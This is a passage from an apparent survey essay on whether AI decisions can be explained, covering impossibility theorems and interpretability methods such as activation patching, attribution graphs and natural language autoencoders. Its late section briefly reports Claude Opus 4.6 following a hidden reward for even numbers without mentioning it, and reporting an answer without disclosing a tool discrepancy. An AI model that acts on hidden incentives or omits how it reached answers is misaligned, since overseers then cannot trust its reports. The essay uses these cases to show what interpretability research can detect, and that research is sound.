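That is still readable, and for a single answer the bound never gets much higher. A program can print y by containing y and an instruction to print it, so C(y | x) cannot be much greater than the length of y. For the verdict "reject", C(y | x) is tiny, and the theorem requires nothing of the explanation. If the bank's model can output only two words, "reject 0.8, approve 0.2" is a completely faithful explanation of what it does with this form, even though it doesn't mention the postcode. "The postcode decided it", which passed the officer's test, isn't completely faithful, because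 nobody could compute 0.8 from it. So complete faithfulness in this sense is neither necessary nor sufficient for a causal explanation.

An explanation becomes too long to read only when the model is asked for much more at once. Suppose a user asks for the default rates of a million postcodes, each a ten-bit number with no pattern to it, and the model has memorised them all. The complexity of the correct output is about 10 million bits. Because the model is nearly certain of every number, log-perplexity contributes almost nothing, and the explanation has to supply nearly all of those bits, or about 1.4 million characters. At the reading speed Suzuki and Wang cite, 238 words a minute, that would take some 22 hours to read. They make a similar point about weights, which are completely faithful explanations in their sense. The weights of a billion-parameter model, small by current standards,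 typically take up 16 billion bits. A person reading day and night gets through about 4 billion bits a year, so reading them would take about four years.

The theorem applies to anything a computer can run, including a program that looks up default rates in a table. A complete description of that program has to be as long as the program itself. But each output has an obvious cause, the entry in the relevant row, and changing that entry would change the output. A system can therefore be too complex to describe in full even though each of its outputs is easy to explain. Suzuki and Wang point out that internal states can be counted as part of the output, so their result isn't limited to black boxes. The explanation then has to cover more, but the proof still uses no fact about attention, layers or next-token prediction.

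The constant c depends on an assumption about the reader. In the proof it is negative, and its size is more than three times the length of the interpreter. An interpreter that understood English would be a long program. If it took up one megabyte, or 8 million bits, c would subtract over 24 million bits, more than cancelling the 10 million from the postcode example. A tighter proof might reduce the factor of three, but some deduction has to remain, because an explanation doesn't need to list default rates the reader already knows.

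It is also uncertain how complex real environments are in the required sense. The complexity has to come from content that the AI gets right and that no short program could generate. Unpredictability isn't enough. Suzuki and Wang show that if entropy, the average unpredictability of the output, replaces Kolmogorov complexity in the inequality, nothing follows about the length of explanations, because log-perplexity alone is always at least as large as entropy on average. Nobody can compute how much of the required content ordinary language contains. Suzuki and Wang hypothesize that it contains a lot, on the grounds that no one managed to generate good text before large models.

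They conclude that people should give up on complete faithfulness and explain the parts of an AI's behaviour that matter for the application. They leave partial faithfulness and limits on computing time to future work. The theorem doesn't apply to an account of a single refusal, because such an account is partial by nature.

### A simpler function in place of the model

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) also uses Kolmogorov complexity but defines explanation differently. It treats the AI as a function f from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as a simpler function g that approximates f. The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f on every input. Rao's central theorem is that if K(g) is less than K(f) by more than a constant, f and g disagree on at least one input. The proof is short. If f and g agreed on every input, they would be the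 same function, so the short program for g would also be a short program for f.

If the shortest program for the bank's model is a million bits long, the rule "reject applicants from poor districts" must mispredict the model's decision on at least one form. That may be only one form in a trillion, and it may not be the applicant's.

Rao also proves that any explanation much simpler than the model has a worst-case error at least as large as the smallest distance between two different outputs. If the outputs are "approve" and "reject", coded as 1 and 0, this minimum error is 1, but an explanation reaches it by getting a single input wrong. If the output is a probability that can take any value, two outputs can be arbitrarily close, so the minimum is zero. The minimum also does not rise as the explanation gets simpler.

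This undermines Rao's result for regulators, that no framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations humans can interpret, and negligible error. The proof relies on the error becoming "non-negligible" as the gap in complexity widens, which the earlier theorem doesn't establish. Rao has shown only that the three can't be combined if "negligible" means no error on any input.

A further theorem, about random functions, would imply large average errors, but it is wrong as stated. Take a function that assigns 0 or 1 at random to every string of n bits, so its full table has 2ⁿ entries. Rao claims that, almost certainly, every explanation even slightly shorter than the table is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. But an explanation could list the correct outputs for 60% of the inputs and give the rest whichever output is more common among them. It would be wrong on at most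 20% of all inputs and would be only about 60% as long as the table. The counting argument in the proof does work for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length, but that result has little bearing on trained networks, because a random function has no pattern that training could pick up.

Rao also argues that explanations of smooth functions must grow exponentially with the number of input features, and warns that this makes comprehensive explanations of credit decisions intractable. The exponential growth comes from one method of constructing explanations, which divides the input space into small boxes. Rao's proof that no better method exists can't be correct in general, because a model may take fifty fields from a form and use only one of them. A single line then explains the model, however many unused fields the bank adds.

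Rao's analysis is more useful on local explanations, which have to match the model only near a particular input. Rao proves that these are never harder to find than global ones. They can be much easier to find, because a single number can describe the output where it barely changes. Rao suggests that regulators should state the purpose of an explanation, the range of inputs it must cover and how much error they will tolerate. The officer's table could meet such a requirement.

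### What a list of scores leaves out

Both of those theorems give the explainer unlimited information and restrict the length of the result. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) restricts the information instead. It examines what a user of a feature attribution method such as SHAP can infer from the scores alone about how the output would change if the input changed.

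The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on this input, f(x), and its average output on a set of baseline inputs. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate contributions from its features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's contribution. Two popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, have both properties.

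Suppose the bank's model adds a contribution from income to contributions from the other fields. The applicant's income of 42,000 contributes 0.5 to the approval score, and the average contribution of income among the bank's other applicants is also 0.5. Any complete and linear method must then give income an attribution score of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The attribution score is zero whether a pay rise would help or hurt the applicant, so an applicant who read it as "income makes no difference" would be wrong in either case.

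Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can always happen if the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for neural networks of reasonable size. For any behaviour near the input, and any score, there is a model with that behaviour and that score. The trick is to leave the model alone near the input and change what it does far away, which shifts the baseline average. They express the result in terms of a statistical test. Let specificity be the guaranteed probability of accepting "a higher income helps" when it is true, and sensitivity the guaranteed probability of rejecting it when it is false. If the test uses only the scores, then

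$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Tossing a coin achieves one half for each, which is as good as this allows.

"Guaranteed" means in the worst case over all models in the class, so the theorem leaves open how well the methods work on trained networks. To test this, the researchers trained ten networks on each of several standard datasets and used the scores to judge in which direction to change a feature and whether the feature mattered at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing at both. On tabular data, simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input could do better, while on images every method did about as well as chance. The researchers also proved that the plain gradient, the slope of the output at the input, always detects whether sufficiently small changes to a feature affect the output, so the theorem doesn't extend to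 attribution methods in general.

The impossibility proof no longer applies once the user can run the model. To find the right answers for their experiments, Bilodeau and colleagues made twenty copies of each example, changed one feature and recorded the outputs, much as the loan officer did. They recommend the same approach to users who have a specific question.

The theorem shows that SHAP scores alone don't support conclusions about what would have happened otherwise. This is a difficulty for Sarkar's argument, which counts SHAP among the explanations that do represent a mechanism. The theorem doesn't apply to the model's text.

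A more recent theorem concerns explanations that must stay the same when a bank retrains its model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. The proof assumes only that many models are about equally good. If income and postcode are correlated, one accurate model may rely mainly on income and another mainly on postcode. A ranking that includes both features and stays the same for both models must be wrong about at least one model. The problem disappears if the ranking can change from one model to the next. The applicant can accept that, because they want to know what this model did with this form, even if next year's model might do something else.

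### Two results about transformers

None of these proofs depends on the model being a transformer. But *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) uses the architecture, and its result holds for every setting of the weights.

People often read attribution scores as parts of a sum, so that deleting a word should lower the output by that word's score. A model that really worked like this would be additive:

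$$F(t_1,\dots,t_n) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w(t_i),$$

where F is the log-odds of one answer over another, b is a fixed offset, and w(tᵢ) is the weight of the token at position i. Leemann and colleagues prove that a transformer without information about token positions can't compute any function of this form, apart from trivial ones that are constant or depend only on the first token. Letting a token's weight vary with its position doesn't help.

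The proof uses an input that repeats one word, such as "late late late". Attention averages value vectors, and every copy of "late" has the same one, so their average is that vector whether there are two copies or twenty. Every later step then gets the same input, so the output is the same too. The same argument applies at each layer of a deeper network. By contrast, an additive model in which "late" has a weight of −2 would output −4 for two copies and −6 for three (taking b as zero).

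Practical transformers usually have information about positions, which lets them distinguish two copies of a word from three. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that no feed-forward block of reasonable size could undo the averaging for every possible sequence. To check, they trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, three older language models that use positions, on artificial data in which the true relationship was additive. When they fed in the word "perfect" repeated different numbers of times, the outputs hardly changed. This is good evidence about how such models tend to behave, but the strict impossibility proof doesn't apply to models that use positions. The proof also fails if every input begins with a special marker, as inputs to BERT normally do, because each extra "late" then reduces the marker's share of the average, and a large enough feed-forward block could compute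 the number of copies from that share.

Leemann and colleagues propose replacing the single weight with two numbers per token, a value v and an importance s. The output is the average of the values, weighted by exp(s). Suppose "defaulted" has a value of −4 and a weight of 3, and "employed" has a value of +2 and a weight of 1. Together they give (−12 + 2)/4 = −2.5. A second "employed" raises this to (−12 + 4)/5 = −1.6, whereas adding the values would have given −2 and then 0. Transformers can represent such functions exactly. If a model computes one over a vocabulary of V tokens, 2V − 1 forward passes are enough in principle to recover all the values and importances (up to a constant added to every s).

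Real models don't fit this form exactly either, but the two-number explanations predicted the effect of deleting up to ten words with as much as 70% less error than the next-best method. On a different test, which uses the scores to choose which words to delete first, SHAP did as well on average as the best version of the new method. So scores that cannot be exactly right for a transformer may still rank the words usefully. The theorem rules out explanations that give each word a number and add the numbers up, which doesn't include a statement like "The postcode decided it".

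In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) study methods that examine one part of a network at a time. Their test case is a language of nested brackets, in which "[()]" is correct and "([)]" is not. To continue a string correctly, a program must remember which brackets are still open. The textbook solution is to keep a stack, adding each opening bracket and removing it when its closing bracket arrives. Earlier researchers had found stack-like attention patterns in trained transformers.

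Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can generate the language perfectly with uniform attention, which gives every earlier token the same weight. The vectors for a matching pair of brackets can cancel out, so in "[()" the round brackets contribute nothing to the total, and what is left shows that the square bracket is still open. The feed-forward block detects this. An analyst who looked only at the attention pattern would see equal weights and learn nothing about how the network solves the task. Similarly, finding that the bank's model spreads its attention evenly over the form wouldn't show that every field mattered equally.

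A similar theorem holds for weights. Take a large transformer with random weights, and pick any of its weight matrices. There are almost always two ways to set some of the network's weights to zero so that the resulting networks approximate two smaller transformers that do different things, but the chosen matrix is the same in both networks. So nobody could tell from that matrix alone which of the two functions the network computes.

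These proofs show only that certain networks exist, and training might not produce them. To test this, Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers from 40 random starting points on bracket strings. The networks predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy, but the average difference between two networks' attention patterns was about 2.2, on a measure where random patterns score 2.85. When the researchers fixed the first layer to pass on only each bracket's type and depth, the average difference fell to 0.24, so some of the variety depends on how much freedom the rest of the network has.

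Wen and colleagues say their results don't contradict research that reconstructs circuits across a whole network. An analyst who traces the brackets through both layers could discover the cancellation, though such research has its own difficulties, including the effort of finding circuits and the possibility that several fit equally well.

### The theorem that "by design" would need

The table compares the main theorems on four of the eight choices.

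| Theorem | Information allowed | What the explanation must cover | Standard | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suzuki and Wang | unlimited | the probability of every possible output | exact and short | any AI |
| Rao | unlimited | every input | exact and simpler than the model | any AI |
| Bilodeau and colleagues | attribution scores | changes near one input | better than chance in the worst case | some models in any rich class |
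| Leemann and colleagues | unlimited | every input | exact, in additive form | every transformer without position information |
| Wen and colleagues | one attention pattern or weight matrix | how the network works | enough to identify the algorithm or function | some transformers |

None of them is specifically about a model explaining itself. A theorem that supported Sarkar's "cannot" would be about a model explaining a single output of its own. It would use a causal standard like the officer's and allow the explanation to leave things out. It would also have to cover every transformer capable of doing the job, since one that could explain itself would show that the design doesn't rule out self-explanation.

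Let θ stand for the weights and x for a loan form. Let A(x) be the set of factors that would have changed the decision if they had been different, and r(x) the factor that the model names when asked why. The claim would be that, for every θ,

$$\Pr_x\big[\,r(x) \in A(x)\,\big] \le b + \varepsilon,$$

where b is the success rate of someone who guesses from general knowledge of lending, and ε is a small margin.

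The claim is false in this form. One can choose weights that make a network reject every loan applicant from a poor district, approve everyone else, and answer every "why?" with "because of the postcode", which would always be correct. Sarkar could reply that this network is only reciting a sentence. But a network could instead decide small loans by postcode and large ones by income. The correct reason would then vary between applications, and each application would contain everything needed to work it out. A large enough transformer could therefore give the right reason in each case, and researchers can test this on networks whose mechanism they know.

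The claim could instead be about grounding. A proof would then have to show that, for every θ, overwriting the internal states that led to the decision while leaving the text unchanged never changes the reply to match the new states. This would capture what Sarkar means by a lack of access. The key-value cache is the obstacle, because the proof would have to show that it cannot carry any useful information about the decision to the reply.

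An impossibility proof could also start from limits on computation. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, and a decision might need all of them, so a later pass of the same depth would have too few layers to work out the reason as well. This argument could yield a theorem about the architecture. The theorem would have to account for a fifty-token reply involving about fifty passes, and it would apply only to sufficiently hard decisions, which rules out simple ones such as rejecting people by postcode.

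The remaining option is to drop "every θ" and prove something about the weights that training on ordinary text tends to produce. This may well be the most realistic version of the claim, since such training rewards plausible reasons and the text contains no record of the model's activations. But the theorem would be about how companies train transformers, and it could fail to hold for transformers trained differently. No published result appears to have any of these forms.

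## The view that outside analysis can find the causes

A researcher can pause a transformer at any layer, overwrite some of its activations and let it continue. If the output changes, those activations were among its causes, regardless of how the model explains the output. People who rely on such experiments can accept Sarkar's doubts about self-explanations, but they reject Saba's claim that nobody can explain a neural network and Truong's conclusion that an audit record should leave out the reasons.

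### Activation patching

The basic experiment is activation patching, which Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates with grammar. A model should continue "The manager" with "is" and "The managers" with "are". To test whether one component, such as an attention head, carries the difference between singular and plural, a researcher takes three steps:

1. Run the model on "The managers" and save the component's activation.
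2. Run it on "The manager" and record y, the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is".
3. Run it on "The manager" again with the saved activation in place of the component's own, and record y again.

The change in y is the component's indirect effect:

$$\mathrm{IE}(a) = y(x_{\text{original}};\; a \leftarrow a_{\text{patch}}) - y(x_{\text{original}}).$$

Suppose y is −4 for "The manager" and +4 for "The managers", and patching one head raises y from −4 to −1. Then the head's effect is 3, out of a total difference of 8.

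The loan officer's table showed that the postcode mattered. Patching between two forms that differ only in postcode would begin to show how it affected the verdict, by finding the components that carry its effect. Patching doesn't change the form's text, so it doesn't make the address contradict itself, though it might make the network's internal state inconsistent.

When there is no suitable second input, researchers often set the activation to zero or to its average over many texts. Either can produce a state that the network never reaches by itself, which is the same problem as with the deleted postcode, but inside the network. Mueller repeats an example from Neel Nanda in which the joint activations of two neurons always lie on a circle. Their average is the centre of the circle, which they never reach.

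A successful patch also supports less than people often claim. Joshi and colleagues discuss experiments that make a chatbot refuse a request by changing its activations. Such an experiment shows that intervening at that point changes refusals under the tested conditions, but not that those activations are *the* mechanism of refusal or that the effect will carry over to new kinds of prompt.

### Causal abstraction

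Patching identifies which components matter but not what they compute. A researcher can investigate what they compute by writing down a simple algorithm and testing whether the network responds to interventions as the algorithm would. If it does, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

The bank's model rejects everyone from the poor district, but rejects people from the rich district only if they earn under 20,000. A researcher might propose that the model computes D (whether the district is poor) and L (whether the income is under 20,000), then rejects the application if either is true. The researcher suspects that a certain part of the residual stream holds D. To check this with an interchange intervention, they run the model on a successful application from the rich district, save the activations in that part, and insert them into runs on applications from the poor district.

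With D switched to "no", the algorithm approves an applicant who earns 42,000 but still rejects one who earns 15,000. If the network does the same after the swap, the part probably holds D. If the part had held the final verdict instead, the swap would have produced an approval in both cases. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

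A single neuron seldom holds a variable like D. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe the usual solution, distributed alignment search. An invertible function φ, the alignment map, converts the activations into new coordinates. The researcher swaps only the coordinates assigned to D and converts the result back:

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_{\text{source}})\ \text{on the coordinates for } D,\ \ \phi(h_{\text{base}})\ \text{on the rest}\big).$$

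Training adjusts φ so that the network's outputs after such swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible. The researcher then measures how often they match on new examples. In most studies φ is linear, so, roughly speaking, it can rotate the activations but not bend them.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a network and an algorithm can agree exactly under interventions even when there is no answer to where the network represents a variable such as D. A stricter definition, constructive causal abstraction, requires a separate block of the network's variables for each variable of the algorithm.

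### Attribution graphs

Causal abstraction tests an algorithm that somebody has already thought of. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, wanted a method that could also find mechanisms nobody had thought of. A wiring diagram of neurons is hard to read because one neuron usually takes part in many unrelated computations. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's feed-forward blocks. Only a few of the transcoder's units, called features, are active at once. Researchers label each feature by reading texts that activate it, so one that is active in passages about Texas gets the label "Texas". For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, the largest transcoder had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token on average.

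Substituting the transcoder for the feed-forward blocks produces a replacement model that copies the original imperfectly. In tests on a smaller 18-layer model, the best replacement model had the same most likely next token as the original 50% of the time, on prompts that excluded the easiest predictions.

To study one prompt, the researchers add an error term at each layer of the copy, equal to the difference between the original block's output and the transcoder's. They also freeze the attention weights at their values in the original run. The corrected copy then reproduces the original's activations and output exactly. The error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the copy and the original work in the same way.

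Freezing attention makes the direct influence of one feature on another a simple product. If feature s has activation $a_s$ and its connection to feature t has weight $w_{s\to t}$, then

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t},$$

and the total input to t is the sum of these contributions. A "Dallas" feature with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 would add 2 to the input of a "Texas" feature. An attribution graph shows the tokens, active features, error terms and likely outputs, with an arrow for each contribution. Nothing leads into an error term, so any influence from one has an unknown origin.

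Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. Removing the least influential parts shrinks the number of nodes about tenfold and reduces the behaviour the graph explains by about 20%. The researchers then manually group features with related meanings.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The answer alone doesn't show whether the model went from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or directly from Dallas to Austin because it had seen enough similar sentences in training.

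The graph contained both a two-step route and a more direct one. In the two-step route, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, while the word "capital" activated features that promote the name of some capital. These two sets of features together activated features that promote "Austin".

Because the graph describes the corrected copy, the researchers tested its predictions on the original model. They inhibited one group of features at a time by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal value. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model produced words that weren't capitals.

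Then they replaced the intermediate step. They ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found the features for California. When they inhibited the "Texas" features in the original Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". They also tried other substitutes, and places other than US states sometimes needed a stronger intervention.

"It said Austin because it had identified the state as Texas" is therefore a causal explanation. It names a factor inside the network, and changing that factor changed the answer in the way the explanation implies. Researchers could establish this without asking the model anything. The "say a capital" experiment also suggests that the state and the request for a capital combine, since without the request the model stopped naming capitals. This counts against the objection that "California" features could promote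 any word associated with California, with no second step.

The interventions were fairly coarse because the researchers changed whole groups of features at once. Ameisen and colleagues say they typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. However, they fixed the labels and groups before measuring any effects, which strengthens their results. The experiments are good evidence that a Texas step exists and matters, but poor evidence of how much it contributes to the answer compared with the shortcut.

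Saba's argument implied that even this much was impossible. But he granted that a collection of units can represent a recognisable feature, and the Dallas experiment required only that.

### How often it works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave what they judged to be satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published only the successes, and they say that even these captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

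Many failures come from freezing attention. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model in what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because a feature marking the correct answer was active on that option. It did not show how the model had picked out 1945, because the model did this through attention, which the graph treats as fixed. A graph of the loan decision might similarly show information arriving from the postcode without showing why the model attended to it.

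Error terms can also hide all the relevant computation. When the researchers requested malware in scrambled spelling and capitals, almost every node on those words was an error term, so they couldn't trace the refusal to its source. A graph of active features leaves out features that matter because they are inactive. For example, a model may invent an answer because familiar names have suppressed its "can't answer" features.

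Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs' predictions by switching features off. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching the first one off. Disturbances to the corrected copy and the original had similar effects one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The transcoder can also leave out real structure. On a prompt about Copenhagen, a version with a separate transcoder for each layer showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features repeatedly reinforcing one another, while the cross-layer version showed no such loop. Feature labels are often wrong in detail. The researchers misread several addition features when they relied on text examples alone, even though addition is a case where they could check features against every problem.

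The missing causes might still be found despite these failures. The activations and attention weights are all available, and the error terms measure how much the transcoder has missed. But the analysis succeeds in only a quarter of cases, so an applicant who wants to know why a bank refused a loan can't count on getting an answer.

### Work since then

Other groups have taken up the method. On Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) applies the method to the Qwen-3 family of open models. Computing a graph takes seconds for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a model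 that processes images as well as text, though human experts still derive the final circuit from the graph.

A different approach produces the labels in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, begin with two copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a description z. The other, the reconstructor, receives only z and tries to rebuild h. Training minimises the average error

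$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2,$$

where AR(z) is the rebuilt activation. The trained pairs recovered 60–80% of the variance in the activations. Nothing in this formula requires z to be true or even readable. The researchers encouraged readability by first training both copies on summaries of texts and then penalising the verbaliser for drifting too far from that style.

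A description that permits good reconstruction captures what an activation contains, but some of that content, such as an applicant's telephone number, may have no effect on the output. So the researchers edited descriptions and looked for effects. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet to complete. The description of its activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit, and the model's second line ended with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, rebuilt activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's own activation. When the added difference was large enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

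Here the edited description contained the word "mouse", which might have promoted that word directly. In another experiment that avoids this problem, a user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and altered the activations to match, and odd answers became much more common. The edit concerned only the reward, so it's hard to see how it could have favoured odd numbers except through the formula.

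The most useful case for an auditor combines both methods. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculating tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, so a user couldn't have learned from the reply how it had reached that answer. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool. An attribution graph supported this. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still processing the question, and the final answer drew on them more strongly than on the tool's result.

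The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims recurring at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They could check these claims against the text, but the only comparable check on a claim about what the model was computing is an intervention or a second method.

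### Several circuits for one behaviour

Two analysts might find different circuits that each reproduce a network's behaviour perfectly. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to test every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, each had about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates.

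One component can have several interpretations. For example, a neuron's activation might be 0 when both inputs are off, 0.5 when one is on and 1 when both are on. The neuron is an OR gate if activations above 0.3 count as "true", but an AND gate if only those above 0.8 do.

Starting from algorithms instead of circuits didn't yield a single explanation either. The researchers tested two algorithms for XOR and found 159 alignments across both, all with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on more tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also notes that a circuit can have more than one valid alignment with the same abstraction.

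These counts overstate the disagreement somewhat. The 85 circuits can include two that differ only by a harmless extra connection. Méloux and colleagues also treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, but a network can run the same algorithm in two places. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel mechanisms in almost every prompt they studied. It is also uncertain whether large language models behave like tiny XOR networks, but, as Méloux and colleagues say, anyone who thinks the problem disappears with scale has to show why.

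The remaining problem is uniqueness. All 85 circuits give the same output for every input, so they all imply the same answer about whether changing the postcode would change the verdict. But they could differ in the steps between input and output, and those steps matter to a regulator who needs to know whether the model estimates default rates or guesses ethnicity. Méloux and colleagues mention the pragmatic response that an explanation need only support prediction and control, which would satisfy the applicant more easily than the regulator.

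More varied experiments can narrow the range of possible explanations. Joshi and colleagues compare the situation to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which seem identical until somebody brings a magnet. On their account, evidence identifies a class of explanations that fit the experiments so far equally well. An analyst can often still state what these explanations have in common.

### Mappings that fit anything

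Sutter and colleagues raise a deeper difficulty, about whether agreement under interchange interventions is evidence at all. They prove that if the alignment map φ can be any invertible function, then under five assumptions every algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. The assumptions are that

- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can;
- different inputs always produce different activations at every layer;
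- every output is reachable from some activation at every layer;
- the network is large enough to have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

The second is close to what Nikolaou and colleagues proved for transformers, and it causes the problem. If an activation identifies the whole input, a flexible enough φ can in effect look up the input, compute whatever value the algorithm needs, and store it in the coordinates set aside for that value. After a swap, φ can convert the result into an activation that produces the required output. The intervention does change the output, but φ has done the computation that the analyst attributes to the network.

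This also happens in practice. In one experiment, language models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". With a flexible φ, the researchers perfectly aligned an algorithm for this task with models whose weights were still random. They also aligned it with trained models too small to have learned the task.

Of the main objections to outside analysis, this one comes closest to a difficulty in principle. It shows that causal abstraction with unrestricted maps can't distinguish a true account from a false one, however many swaps the analyst performs. The result doesn't hold for linear maps, with which alignment improved roughly as the model learned the task and became nearly perfect only in the fully trained model. An analyst can therefore restrict the maps to linear ones, but then has to assume that networks store their variables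 linearly. Sutter and colleagues think there is strong evidence that some concepts are stored in other ways. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes non-linear examples in small specialised networks, but reports that nobody had yet found a causal variable stored that way in a pretrained large language model.

The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that one fitted to limited data will work on new inputs. It is also a weaker objection to the Dallas experiment. The researchers took features from a transcoder trained to imitate the feed-forward blocks, labelled those features, and only then tested their effects. They didn't train a map to make the California swap produce "Sacramento".

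### Causes with a backup

Patching one component at a time can miss real causes. Mueller borrows a philosopher's example in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If both rocks hit at the same moment and either alone would have broken the bottle, a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause. Similarly, the bank's model might have two components, one that responds to the postcode and one that responds to the street name, each enough on its own to cause a refusal.

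Language models contain backup attention heads, which take over a task only when another head stops working. If the backup compensates only partly, an analyst can discover the main head by disabling it. The analyst can discover the backup only after disabling the main head. In the other case, several components are fully active and each is sufficient on its own. Mueller notes that nobody had yet demonstrated this in a large language model. Usually the components' effects add up, so each one's effect can be measured.

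Analysts can look for backups by disabling the components they have already found and searching again. Similarly, the officer can change the whole address instead of the postcode alone. Analysts can also activate a component where it is normally inactive, which shows whether it is sufficient for the effect even if it isn't necessary. They can therefore still find causes when there are backups, but they need more experiments. A thousand components form 499,500 pairs, and nobody could test every possible combination.

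Mueller also warns against assuming that the first event in a causal chain caused the last. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking caused the survival, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. An attribution graph consists of such links, so arrows from "Dallas" to "Texas" and from "Texas" to "Austin" don't establish that "Dallas" affected the answer. Lindsey and colleagues had to test that separately by inhibiting "Dallas", and the model then named other capitals.

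Yet an explanation would have gaps if every component in it had to affect the output. A published circuit for continuing numbered lists in a small model, Pythia 70M, contained a feature for "next in sequence" with nothing leading into it. Mueller looked for what caused that feature instead of what caused the output, and found several origins, including features that detect particular numbers and others that detect rising sequences.

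### The cost of the search

Trying every circuit was possible for a network with six hidden neurons. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham studied how the effort grows with network size. They proved that many versions of finding circuits are intractable for simple feed-forward networks, as are several kinds of approximation. Some more modest versions are tractable.

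Intractability results of this kind usually rest on unproved assumptions. The main one is that P differs from NP, which would mean that no fast general method exists for a large family of search problems. A stronger assumption, also unproved, is commonly needed to prove that a search stays hard even when some quantity, such as the size of the circuit, is small.

The hardness results concern how much computation is needed, mostly to guarantee an answer. Assuming P differs from NP, no efficient method is sure to find, for example, the smallest circuit in every network. The results don't rule out that the circuit exists or that a good guess is easy to check. Testing the Texas step took a few extra runs of the model and didn't require a proof that the circuit was the smallest possible.

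The effort this analysis takes matters more when someone needs to show that a cause is absent. The bank needs only one successful intervention to show that the postcode affected a refusal, but to show that the applicant's ethnicity had no effect by any route, it would have to rule out every combination of components that might carry the information. Lindsey and colleagues similarly conclude that when they check a model for dangerous behaviour, failing to find a problem is only weak evidence that there isn't one, because their methods could so easily miss the relevant computation.

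## The view that explanations can be built into the network

The bank could avoid much of this search by choosing a model whose internal variables it knows before the model makes any decisions. People who want to build such models think transformers are opaque because of how companies train them. Barez and colleagues observe that people specify how a network learns but not what it learns. Madsen and colleagues argue that because ordinary training rewards only good predictions, it does not push the network's internal variables to match ideas that people use. Supporters of this approach would choose the variables first and make the network compute through them.

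### Transformers compiled from programs

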